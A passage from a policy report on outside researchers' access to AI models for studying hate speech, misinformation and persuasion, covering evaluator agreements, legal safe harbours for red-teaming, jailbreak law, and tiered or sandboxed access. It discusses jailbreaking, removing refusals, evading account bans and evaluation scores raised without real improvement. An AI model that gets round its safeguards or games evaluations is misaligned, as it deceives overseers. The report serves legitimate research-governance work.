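Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

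The November announcement partly supports Meinke's complaint. In it, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. But the list covered the first stage of the work and included the word "selected", so OpenAI may believe that it can start with a small part and add more. Both accounts could be honest if the agreement never fixed how much Apollo would receive, or when.

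Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo did not have enough access to assess the claims it was supposed to examine. If so, even a very good team could finish its four months without an answer. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo signed anyway, which was reasonable for a pilot but left it dependent on OpenAI's goodwill.

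Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. This was a useful protection, because readers of the final reports might otherwise have mistaken a narrow assessment for a thorough one.

A university lab would have less bargaining power than Apollo, so it should settle the terms of access before it recruits volunteers or hires staff. For the conspiracy experiment, the agreement would need to specify the exact model version and which refusals the developer will remove, and guarantee access until the last participant has finished. If it only required "access to a helpful-only model", the company could supply an older model with which the lab could not answer its research question.

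### Companies choose their own critics

A company that selects its evaluators can avoid those most likely to embarrass it. Even if it rejects no one, researchers who depend on it for access may propose less critical studies. Each Transluce employee who works on OpenAI's premises needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic may reject applicants to its researcher programme for any reason and does not explain rejections.

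Both rules have ordinary explanations. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to before letting outsiders into its offices. Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, too many to answer individually. But a hate speech researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company disliked the topic, doubted the method or had run out of credits.

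Money can also affect independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline, including METR, which accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR does accept access and usage credits from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so even an evaluator that takes no payment has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

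Selected evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings. METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused concern among experts, according to NPR, and Apollo has publicly criticised OpenAI. Both organisations are well known, so a company would find it awkward to drop them. A doctoral student using a company's free credits might be much more careful about publishing such findings.

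Companies could answer part of this objection by publishing how many applications they receive in each field, how many they accept, and the criteria they use. An outside panel could also review a sample of rejections. These measures would make a pattern of favouring friendly researchers visible, though they would not prevent it.

### Researchers at small and foreign institutions

Anthropic's researcher programme is closed to people in countries where Claude is not officially available. These people may be the best at testing how a model behaves in their own language, and speakers of that language elsewhere may already be using the model. Begmuratov's course project got its Uzbek results from small open-weight models, which anyone can run, but leading closed models may not have the same weakness.

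The strictest programmes favour large American organisations. Anthropic first gave Mythos, its most dangerous cybersecurity model, almost entirely to US organisations, and Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about falling behind. Independent researchers can't get above the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program, however skilled they are.

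Anthropic says it considers whether it can verify an applicant, whether someone might divert the model to another use, and whether anyone could compel the applicant to share it. The last concern is serious for persuasion research, because an authoritarian government could order a university to hand over its account and then use the model to write propaganda. There is much less reason to exclude a foreign lab that wants only hateful posts for testing a filter, because the same government could download a model that writes crude hate speech.

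Security rules could unintentionally exclude small institutions. A large university has staff who can set up secure logins and respond to an alert at night, while a small charity may have one part-time technician. A developer could reduce the burden by limiting what each lab can do with the model. For example, a lab that needs 2,000 short posts could submit its requests through a shared service run by a larger university and receive only the text, so it would not hold an access key that could be stolen.

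### Review before publication

Companies that give evaluators confidential access usually want to see the results first. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* decided what METR could disclose of their non-public information.

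OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, it also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. Both are reasonable aims. A lab that finds an easy jailbreak should not announce it while it still works. But approval by a communications department lets a company protect its reputation as well as its secrets, and readers can't know what it asked an evaluator to change.

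The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 would cause a particular problem for hate speech researchers. They make all text from a non-public model confidential, and define a non-public model as one that the company has not released by the time of publication. Text from an early version of an ordinary model might stop being confidential when OpenAI releases that model. OpenAI may never release a helpful-only version, so text from that version would stay confidential unless the company agreed otherwise.

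Under such a contract, Becker and colleagues could not have put hateful samples from a helpful-only model on Zenodo without OpenAI's permission. Other labs could not have checked the labels or tested new detectors on the samples. In another of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be out of date. A contract for this kind of research should explicitly allow the lab to share the generated text with other vetted researchers.

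The newer agreements for embedded assessors give evaluators more freedom. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Before publishing something it learned from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

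Transluce has similar rights and will list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see what OpenAI removed. However, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If that rule were applied to a helpful-only model, an entire persuasion study would go unpublished.

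For academic work, a fixed waiting period before publication would be better than giving the company a right of approval, because the company could delay embarrassing results but not block them. The company could have, say, 60 days to fix a flaw and to identify trade secrets or working jailbreaks. After that the researchers would be free to publish, and an outside arbitrator would settle any disagreement over what to leave out.

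### Loss of access

Vetted users can lose access to a model without doing anything wrong. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model. Partners using Mythos 5, the restricted version, lost access too. The technology news site DIGIT reports that Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, while other American and international partners were still waiting.

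An interruption like this could ruin an experiment. If researchers lost access to a model after testing half their volunteers, they could not simply finish with another one, because differences between the two halves might come from the models. Recruiting everyone again would cost money, and it might be too late to repeat an experiment about a recent event, such as an assassination attempt.

Developers need to be able to cut off access immediately when they suspect theft or misuse. They have less reason to withhold an explanation or to leave an innocent lab waiting for months. An agreement could let the developer suspend access immediately for security reasons, require it to explain the decision within a few days, and let the lab appeal to someone who was not involved in the decision. If the developer withdrew a model for commercial reasons, it could still let current studies finish.

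Anthropic's usage policy forbids anyone to get round a ban by using another account, and forbids customers to provide access to a person Anthropic has banned. A researcher who is banned over a misunderstood hate speech study therefore can't continue on a colleague's account, and the mistake could end the study unless the researcher wins an appeal.

### Who should do the vetting

An outside body could do much of the vetting, assessing both the applicant and the study, while the developer keeps a narrow right to object on security grounds. Developers need to know who is using a model and how well that person will protect it, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an experiment on racist jokes is good social science, and they have a stake in that judgement.

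A consortium of universities would understand the research best. It could check that an applicant works where they claim to and that an ethics committee has approved the study, and it could run a secure service for smaller members. Anthropic already lets an organisation's administrators choose who uses its cybersecurity access, and lets a lead scientist add lab members to the discounted plan. A university could manage its researchers' access in the same way.

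In the Zurich experiment, researchers did not follow their ethics committee's advice, which is a reason not to rely on universities alone. A consortium would need to name an official responsible for each account, who would tell the developer at once when the account holder leaves. It would also need members from outside academia, because universities may be reluctant to reject one another's projects.

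Research funders already read proposals closely, can stop paying a team that breaks its promises, and have links with AI companies. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in a programme that gives scientists free credits. A similar arrangement could give researchers with grants to study persuasion access to a helpful-only model, much as the rare-disease programme offered possible exemptions from biology classifiers. However, journalists and campaign groups rarely have research grants, and a funder that receives free credits from a company may not want to argue with that company.

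A public body that vetted researchers would depend less on the AI companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators, rather than social media platforms, decide which researchers qualify for access to certain platform data. The US government helps approve users of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity tools, which shows that officials can also help decide who gets access to models.

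However, hate speech and misinformation are more political than computer security. A government might favour studies of foreign propaganda over studies of its own supporters, or label criticism as misinformation. Some governments would prefer that nobody did research such as the Oversight Board's test of criticism of rulers. An independent agency with published criteria and a right of appeal would be safer than a ministry, and researchers should be able to go through a university or funder instead.

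For research on hate speech, misinformation and dangerous role-play, a consortium working with funders is probably the best place to start. It could begin with a few studies that can't be done with ordinary accounts or downloadable models, such as the persuasion test of GPT-5.2, and let developers limit the number of requests and the subjects they unlock. But no university or funder can make a company supply the model. If the company refuses, researchers can still test the public product, though the company might not tolerate it.

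## Legal protection for researchers who test without permission

A researcher who tests a public chatbot in ways its rules forbid can lose their account and be sued for breach of contract. The company might also invoke laws written to stop hackers and copyright pirates. Proposals to protect these researchers usually involve a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that shields people who act in good faith and follow set rules. How much a safe harbour would help depends on which of these risks are real.

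### What a researcher stands to lose

An account ban is the most likely penalty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, lost his account there twice after showing that the generator copied existing work. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund.

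Bans can also affect which models researchers study. Masterkey, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension.

A lawsuit is less likely but could cost a researcher far more. Terms of service are a contract, so a company has grounds to sue a researcher who breaks them, although it would struggle to show much damage from a few thousand paid requests. Midjourney's terms at the time warned customers whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

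The clearest example of such a lawsuit is the one the social media company X brought in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT with fake teenage accounts. X sued over how the group had gathered data for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Even a successful defence took about eight months and required lawyers few doctoral students could afford. More than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit, according to a 2023 news report that Longpre and colleagues cite.

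The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not exceed their access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A claim against a researcher for sending requests for hateful content from a valid account would therefore be hard to win. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a worse position, because the company has already told them to stay away.

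### The Copyright Office's decision on jailbreaks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and in the last round several groups asked for one covering research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the request, mainly because this research probably does not violate section 1201.

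The section covers a measure only if people need something, such as a password, to get past it. The Office reasoned that a model's safeguards do not work that way, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. It also thought a jailbreak prompt probably does not count as circumvention, since the system appears to process it like any other prompt.

| What a researcher might do | The Office's view under section 1201 |
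|---|---|
| Use a jailbreak prompt | Probably no violation |
| Open a new account after a ban | Probably no violation, because the login details are valid |
| Retrain a model in a way that weakens its refusals | A claim would face several obstacles |
| Break into the login system | Could be a violation |

If a company did bring a valid claim, the Copyright Office thought fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, would favour the researchers. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless welcomes the Office's reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that such research methods do not violate the section.

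The National Telecommunications and Information Administration partly disagreed with the Copyright Office. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption. This example would rarely apply to hate speech research, which seeks new abusive text rather than the company's instructions. But the disagreement shows that a court could also differ from the Copyright Office, whose view covers only one law and is based on the evidence it received.

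The Office concluded that researchers' real difficulty was the companies' control of the systems. It cited Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal protection does not prevent account bans, and noted that their paper gave no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. The criticism is fair, although people who abandon a project for fear of a lawsuit seldom publish anything about it.

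The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last replies on 22 March 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the exemption for security research would continue until October 2030.

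That exemption does little to help someone testing a chatbot without permission. It requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, and in 2024 the Office declined to interpret it as covering research on biased or discriminatory output. Anyone seeking a separate AI exemption will have a stronger case if they can name studies that researchers dropped because of section 1201.

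### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, make no anti-circumvention claim, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

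The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer them a transparent appeal, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review of proposals, and could not reject research because it went against the company's interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and test only the systems the rules cover. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. They would not disrupt the service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

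| Danger to the researcher | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Not covered | Covered, with a right of appeal |
| Company sues for breach of contract | Covered | Not covered |
| Company sues under hacking or anti-circumvention law | Covered | Not covered |
| Someone else sues | Company vouches for the research | Not covered |
| Criminal prosecution | Not covered | Not covered |
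| Model refuses the request | Not covered | Not covered |

Researchers would usually need both promises, since they could still lose the account their study depends on if they had only the legal one, and could still be sued if they had only the technical one.

Neither promise stops a model from refusing requests, so a safe harbour is most useful to researchers who test the public product, such as those who pose as teenagers or measure how often a chatbot writes racist jokes.

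The proposal also covers some studies more clearly than others. The US Justice Department defines good-faith security research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues widen this to any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, which clearly includes hateful output. But the Potsdam group mainly wanted text for testing other companies' detectors, and the conspiracy experiments examined how volunteers reacted. A company could argue that neither study was designed to find a flaw in its model. A safe harbour for these fields should therefore expressly cover generating material for research, provided the lab stores it securely.

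### What companies offered then and have adopted since

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

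Colleagues also told the researchers that uncertainty may lead people to study milder attacks instead of more offensive ones, or to share their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do safety research. It leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether, so it may understate the effect.

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing. A university lab can't easily tell whether the safe harbour or the prohibition would apply to it, and should ask OpenAI in writing before starting.

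In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that they also promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research, and that they can display a banner saying so on their HackerOne profile.

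The framework covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it protects researchers only once a company adopts it, so they have to check each developer separately. Anthropic, for example, still forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. No developer appears to have promised everything in the technical half, including independent review and guaranteed reinstatement, for work on hate speech, misinformation or role-play.

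A law could protect researchers whether or not companies chose to. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, note that the US Congress has encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. Latvia's defence ministry has drafted a safe harbour for researchers as part of the country's cybersecurity law and consulted the public on it until 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). If such a law protects only the search for security flaws, it will do little for a researcher who collects racist jokes from a model to study hate speech.

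### Reporting flaws to the people who can fix them

Promises of protection usually depend on researchers reporting what they find, but AI has no settled procedure for this. A follow-up paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes three remedies. Researchers would submit standard reports and follow common rules of engagement. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover far more than security flaws and include a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

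A standard report would help in hate speech research because a developer cannot tell from a screenshot of one racist joke whether the model writes such jokes in half its answers or one in a thousand. The report needs to include the number of attempts as well as the number of harmful answers.

It is still unclear where researchers should send such a report. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, says that efforts to catalogue AI vulnerabilities and incidents are fragmented. For example, the AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, the AI Vulnerability Database takes cases from users, and the OECD runs a separate monitor. None of these can fix a model, so a researcher also has to contact the developer.

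Reporting a flaw can also limit what later researchers can study, because the developer may block the jailbreak they need, as OpenAI apparently did after HateBench. Research labs can reduce this loss by saving a dataset before they report the flaw.

### People who only claim to be researchers

The main objection to a safe harbour is that abusers will use it as an excuse. A man who has made a chatbot write threats against his neighbour could say he was testing it.

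Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do rather than who they say they are. An investigator can check afterwards whether the man reported a flaw, kept the threats to himself and left other people alone. If he sent them to his neighbour, he does not qualify, whatever his job is. The Zurich team would not qualify either, despite its university connection, because it experimented on Reddit users without their consent and broke the forum's rules. The reply is convincing for lawsuits, since courts already judge conduct after the event and abusers would be no safer from legal action than they are now.

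It is less convincing for account bans. A company often has to decide within minutes whether to stop an account, before anyone knows what the user will do with the text. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, it would protect some abusers while they were causing harm. The technical safe harbour avoids this if it lets the company suspend an account at once but requires it to restore the account quickly when the user turns out to be a genuine researcher.

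Reviewing those appeals could take a lot of work. Suppose a company suspends 100,000 accounts in a month, of which 50 belong to researchers, and all 50 appeal. If only 1% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, the reviewer receives about 1,000 false claims, and the share of genuine ones is

50 ÷ (50 + 1,000) ≈ 5%

Registration in advance would make it much easier to tell genuine researchers from people who falsely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues sketch a process in which researchers register a study before they begin and can appeal if the company suspends them. A dated plan and ethics committee approval are simple to check, and few people who invent a research project after a ban will have either. Journalists and campaign groups may have no ethics committee, so they would need another way to show that they had planned the work.

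Bans may also deter honest researchers more than abusers. A doctoral student who loses a university account may have to stop working, while a propagandist can open another account or download a model. If researchers avoid testing a weakness that abusers are already using, the company is less likely to hear about it.

Who decides whether testing was done in good faith matters most in borderline cases, such as Meta's use of contractors who posed as teenagers to test rival chatbots. If the rivals decided, they would have an obvious reason to say no, and they might treat an unwelcome academic study the same way. An independent reviewer could ask whether Meta had told its rivals about the dangerous answers and what it had used those answers for.

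Reviewers would also need standards. In disputes over security research, HackerOne tells both sides to look to common best practice, and it gives extortion as a clear example of bad faith. Researchers have no comparable agreement on how to collect hateful text or pose as a suicidal teenager. Professional associations of psychologists and social scientists could write this guidance, which would also help ethics committees.

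### European rules on evaluation and data

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a safe harbour for researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their tests or for what they publish. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

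These terms resemble the 2024 proposal, with a shorter wait before publication. But the protection is for evaluators the company has given access under the code, so it does not clearly extend to someone who tests without asking. The code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Misinformation researchers have a better claim to this access than hate speech researchers. Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks that the code specifically requires companies to assess. It means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A persuasion experiment with a helpful-only model could plausibly fall under that heading. Hate speech is not one of the four, though a company might identify it as a wider risk to society or fundamental rights.

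Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers access to data but not permission to test. Approved researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. A separate provision covers data that the platforms have already made public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

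Whether the act covers chatbots depends on the service. The act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly EU users and that the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. That is well above the threshold, but the Commission still has to designate a service, and a designation limited to search might not cover ordinary conversations.

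The act applies more easily to a chatbot built into a platform that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed its chatbot, Grok. A researcher studying hateful posts that Grok publishes on X therefore has a stronger claim to data than one studying private chats in a separate app.

Researchers could use such data to answer questions that they could not answer by removing safeguards, such as how often people ask a chatbot for racist jokes. But private chats contain far more sensitive material than public posts, so researchers would probably have to use summary figures or work on the company's own secure systems. The act would not protect researchers' accounts from suspension or require a company to supply a helpful-only model.

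### Test material that is illegal to create

A company cannot promise immunity from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that asking a model for some kinds of material can itself be a crime in some countries, even as part of a safety test. The risk is greatest with images and video of child sexual abuse. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours in statute.

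In November 2025 the UK government announced such a scheme through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Until then, anyone who tested whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material risked committing an offence. The amendment lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under set conditions. The government also intended the scheme to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

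Requiring authorisation beforehand is sensible here, although Longpre and colleagues propose the opposite for most research. If investigators judged good faith only afterwards, people who collect abuse images would have a ready defence, and the images would already exist. However, requiring authorisation means that few organisations can do the work. A university group studying sexual role-play with supposed minors would need its own authorisation or a partner that had one, and should not assume that an ethics committee's approval protects it.

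The scheme makes testing lawful but does not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but argued that developers should have to test their models. An authorised outside organisation would still need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model without safeguards, because authorisation does not give it a copy of the model.

Hateful posts and false news stories raise this problem much less often, because generating them for research is legal in most democracies. But laws on incitement and terrorism differ between countries, and some apply to possessing material as well as publishing it. A lab that has a model play an extremist recruiter should get legal advice before storing or sharing the transcripts.

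### US visa restrictions on misinformation researchers

A company's promise cannot protect foreign researchers in the United States from immigration penalties. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa ban on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans", and the government applied it to people who study disinformation and hate speech online. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans. One was Imran Ahmed, a US permanent resident who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Two others lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

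The government said it was resisting foreign censorship, and some of its complaints concerned officials who regulate American companies. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued, arguing that the visa policy punished researchers for their views. On 14 July 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, blocked the government from enforcing it. *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Boasberg found the policy probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He said that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation".

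The order is temporary, and the government could still appeal, according to a Fox News report quoted in The Right Scoop's *Judge Boasberg BLOCKS Trump visa policy* (2026). A foreign doctoral student choosing a subject for the next four years can't safely assume the order will last. Someone refused a visa by a consulate may never learn whether their research was the reason.

The case concerned research on social media, but many of the same people and organisations now test chatbots. A foreign researcher who shows that a model writes racist posts and recommends stronger safeguards could also be accused of favouring censorship. Using a downloaded model would prevent an account ban but not this accusation, because the policy targets what researchers study and recommend.

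## Controlled environments and tiered access

Only the developer of a closed model can give researchers a helpful-only version that will write propaganda. A promise not to sue them doesn't provide that access. The developer may be more willing to grant it if it can control how researchers use the model.

### Structured access and sandboxes

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model, and researchers use it through an interface that allows only certain kinds of study. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and must stop users from getting around these rules by copying or altering the model. An early example was Google's image recognition service, whose face recognition feature covered only a fixed list of celebrities and was available only to customers Google approved.

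Publishing a model with a part missing gives much weaker control. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive replies. The chatbot was unusable as released, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the whole thing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, suggests letting only credentialed researchers download certain very capable models. Downloading would suit a lab that wants to retrain a model, but the developer couldn't take the copies back.

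A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions and outputs from reaching the outside world. It mainly protects the public, although Irregular's August 2026 incident shows that one wrong setting can leave the sandbox open. Structured access does more to protect the developer's weights and trade secrets. Neither does much to protect users whose conversations a researcher wants to study, but a company can protect them by keeping the conversations and releasing only totals.

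### Depth, information and time

Charnock and colleagues classify an outside evaluator's access by how deeply they can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each word, and lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all the model's internal signals.

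The information covers the training data, the settings of the released product, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels of access, each of which includes the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
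|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the option to switch off classifiers | The product's standing instructions, subjects covered in safety training, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds retraining, word probabilities and the classifiers' verdicts | Adds more detailed settings and the methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
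| AL3 | Adds all internal signals and direct access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Using a helpful-only model, or one with its classifiers disabled, counts as black-box access. A company can therefore lift every safeguard without revealing the model's internals, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to refuse a lab that only wants text outputs. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could already provide AL2, but no university hate speech lab appears to get even AL1.

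Most of the studies described earlier would gain little from going deeper, but word probabilities would help with rare behaviour. GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text in 1,836 requests, which left its true rate uncertain. The probability that a model writes a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(reply) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

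A researcher who can see these figures can calculate how likely the model was to begin by agreeing to a hostile request, even if it never did. A chance of one in 20,000 and a chance of one in 20 million would probably both have looked like zero in the Potsdam test. A reply that begins with agreement may still turn out harmless, so the calculation is most useful for choosing which requests to test further. The same figures can help someone work out a model's size and design, so they are available only at AL2.

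In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access, though Goodfire's later agreement with OpenAI covers signals inside models. Researchers who want to know how refusal works internally can start with large open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes software and a shared service that let them inspect and alter such models remotely, without storing them on their own computers.

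### What changes for social harms

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. An evaluator who tests a model's knowledge of weapons can publish a score and keep the answers secret. A lab studying hate speech needs to export the answers, because the hateful posts are its data. The rules on exporting text therefore matter more to that lab than how deeply it can inspect the model.

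Persuasion experiments also need longer access than weapons tests, which are most useful before release and may need only a few weeks. The model version used for persuasion research has to stay available long after release so that other teams can repeat the experiment.

Some social harms also depend on the product and the people using it. Brundage and colleagues give auditors a separate category for "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm. Testing a helpful-only model through an API reveals little about addiction, which develops over months of using an app. Researchers studying addiction would learn more from the product's settings and usage records.

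*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists governments, independent evaluators, and cybersecurity researchers and firms as the groups that want access, but not social scientists. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that structured access should serve social scientists too. They could often manage with less access than a weapons evaluator needs. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) propose "minimal sufficient access". A researcher testing detectors would need only text from one known version of the model.

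### What each control costs the researcher

A developer can combine several controls, and each makes the research harder in some way.

| Control | How it works | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Separate endpoint | Approved accounts reach the unlocked model at its own address | The results may not apply to the public product |
| Unlocking by subject | Safeguards stay on for every other subject | Answers that touch on a blocked subject go missing |
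| Logging | The developer records requests and answers | The developer sees the test questions and what volunteers write |
| Spending and rate limits | The account stops at a set number of requests | Smaller samples |
| No outside network | The model and its output stay on isolated machines | No online tools and no volunteers at home |
| Controlled export | Somebody checks each file before it leaves | Delay, and possibly the loss of text that others need to check |
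| Fixed version | The developer keeps one version available | The findings may not apply to newer models |
| Secure enclave | Hardware hides each side's material from the other | More computing and more preparation |

Lifting safeguards for only some subjects can distort a dataset. If the developer allows hateful text but keeps its weapons classifier on, the classifier may block a post that calls for bombing a mosque. If it blocks most such posts, the research lab will think the model writes milder abuse than it does. The developer should at least tell the lab how many answers it blocked and for which subjects.

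*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why evaluators worry about developers logging their tests. If the logged questions end up in training data, a later model may do well because it has seen them before. A developer that knows how outsiders score a model can also raise the score without improving the model, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to detect an emissions test. Some companies offer not to keep records, but outsiders can't verify that they don't.

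The loss of privacy from logging matters more when volunteers discuss their political beliefs than in a detector study, where the lab will probably publish its requests anyway. But a developer that keeps no records may not notice a stolen access key, so some logging is worth that loss.

Limits on requests reduce precision. If a model writes hateful text with probability *p* in each of *n* independent requests, the margin of error on the measured rate is roughly

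1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

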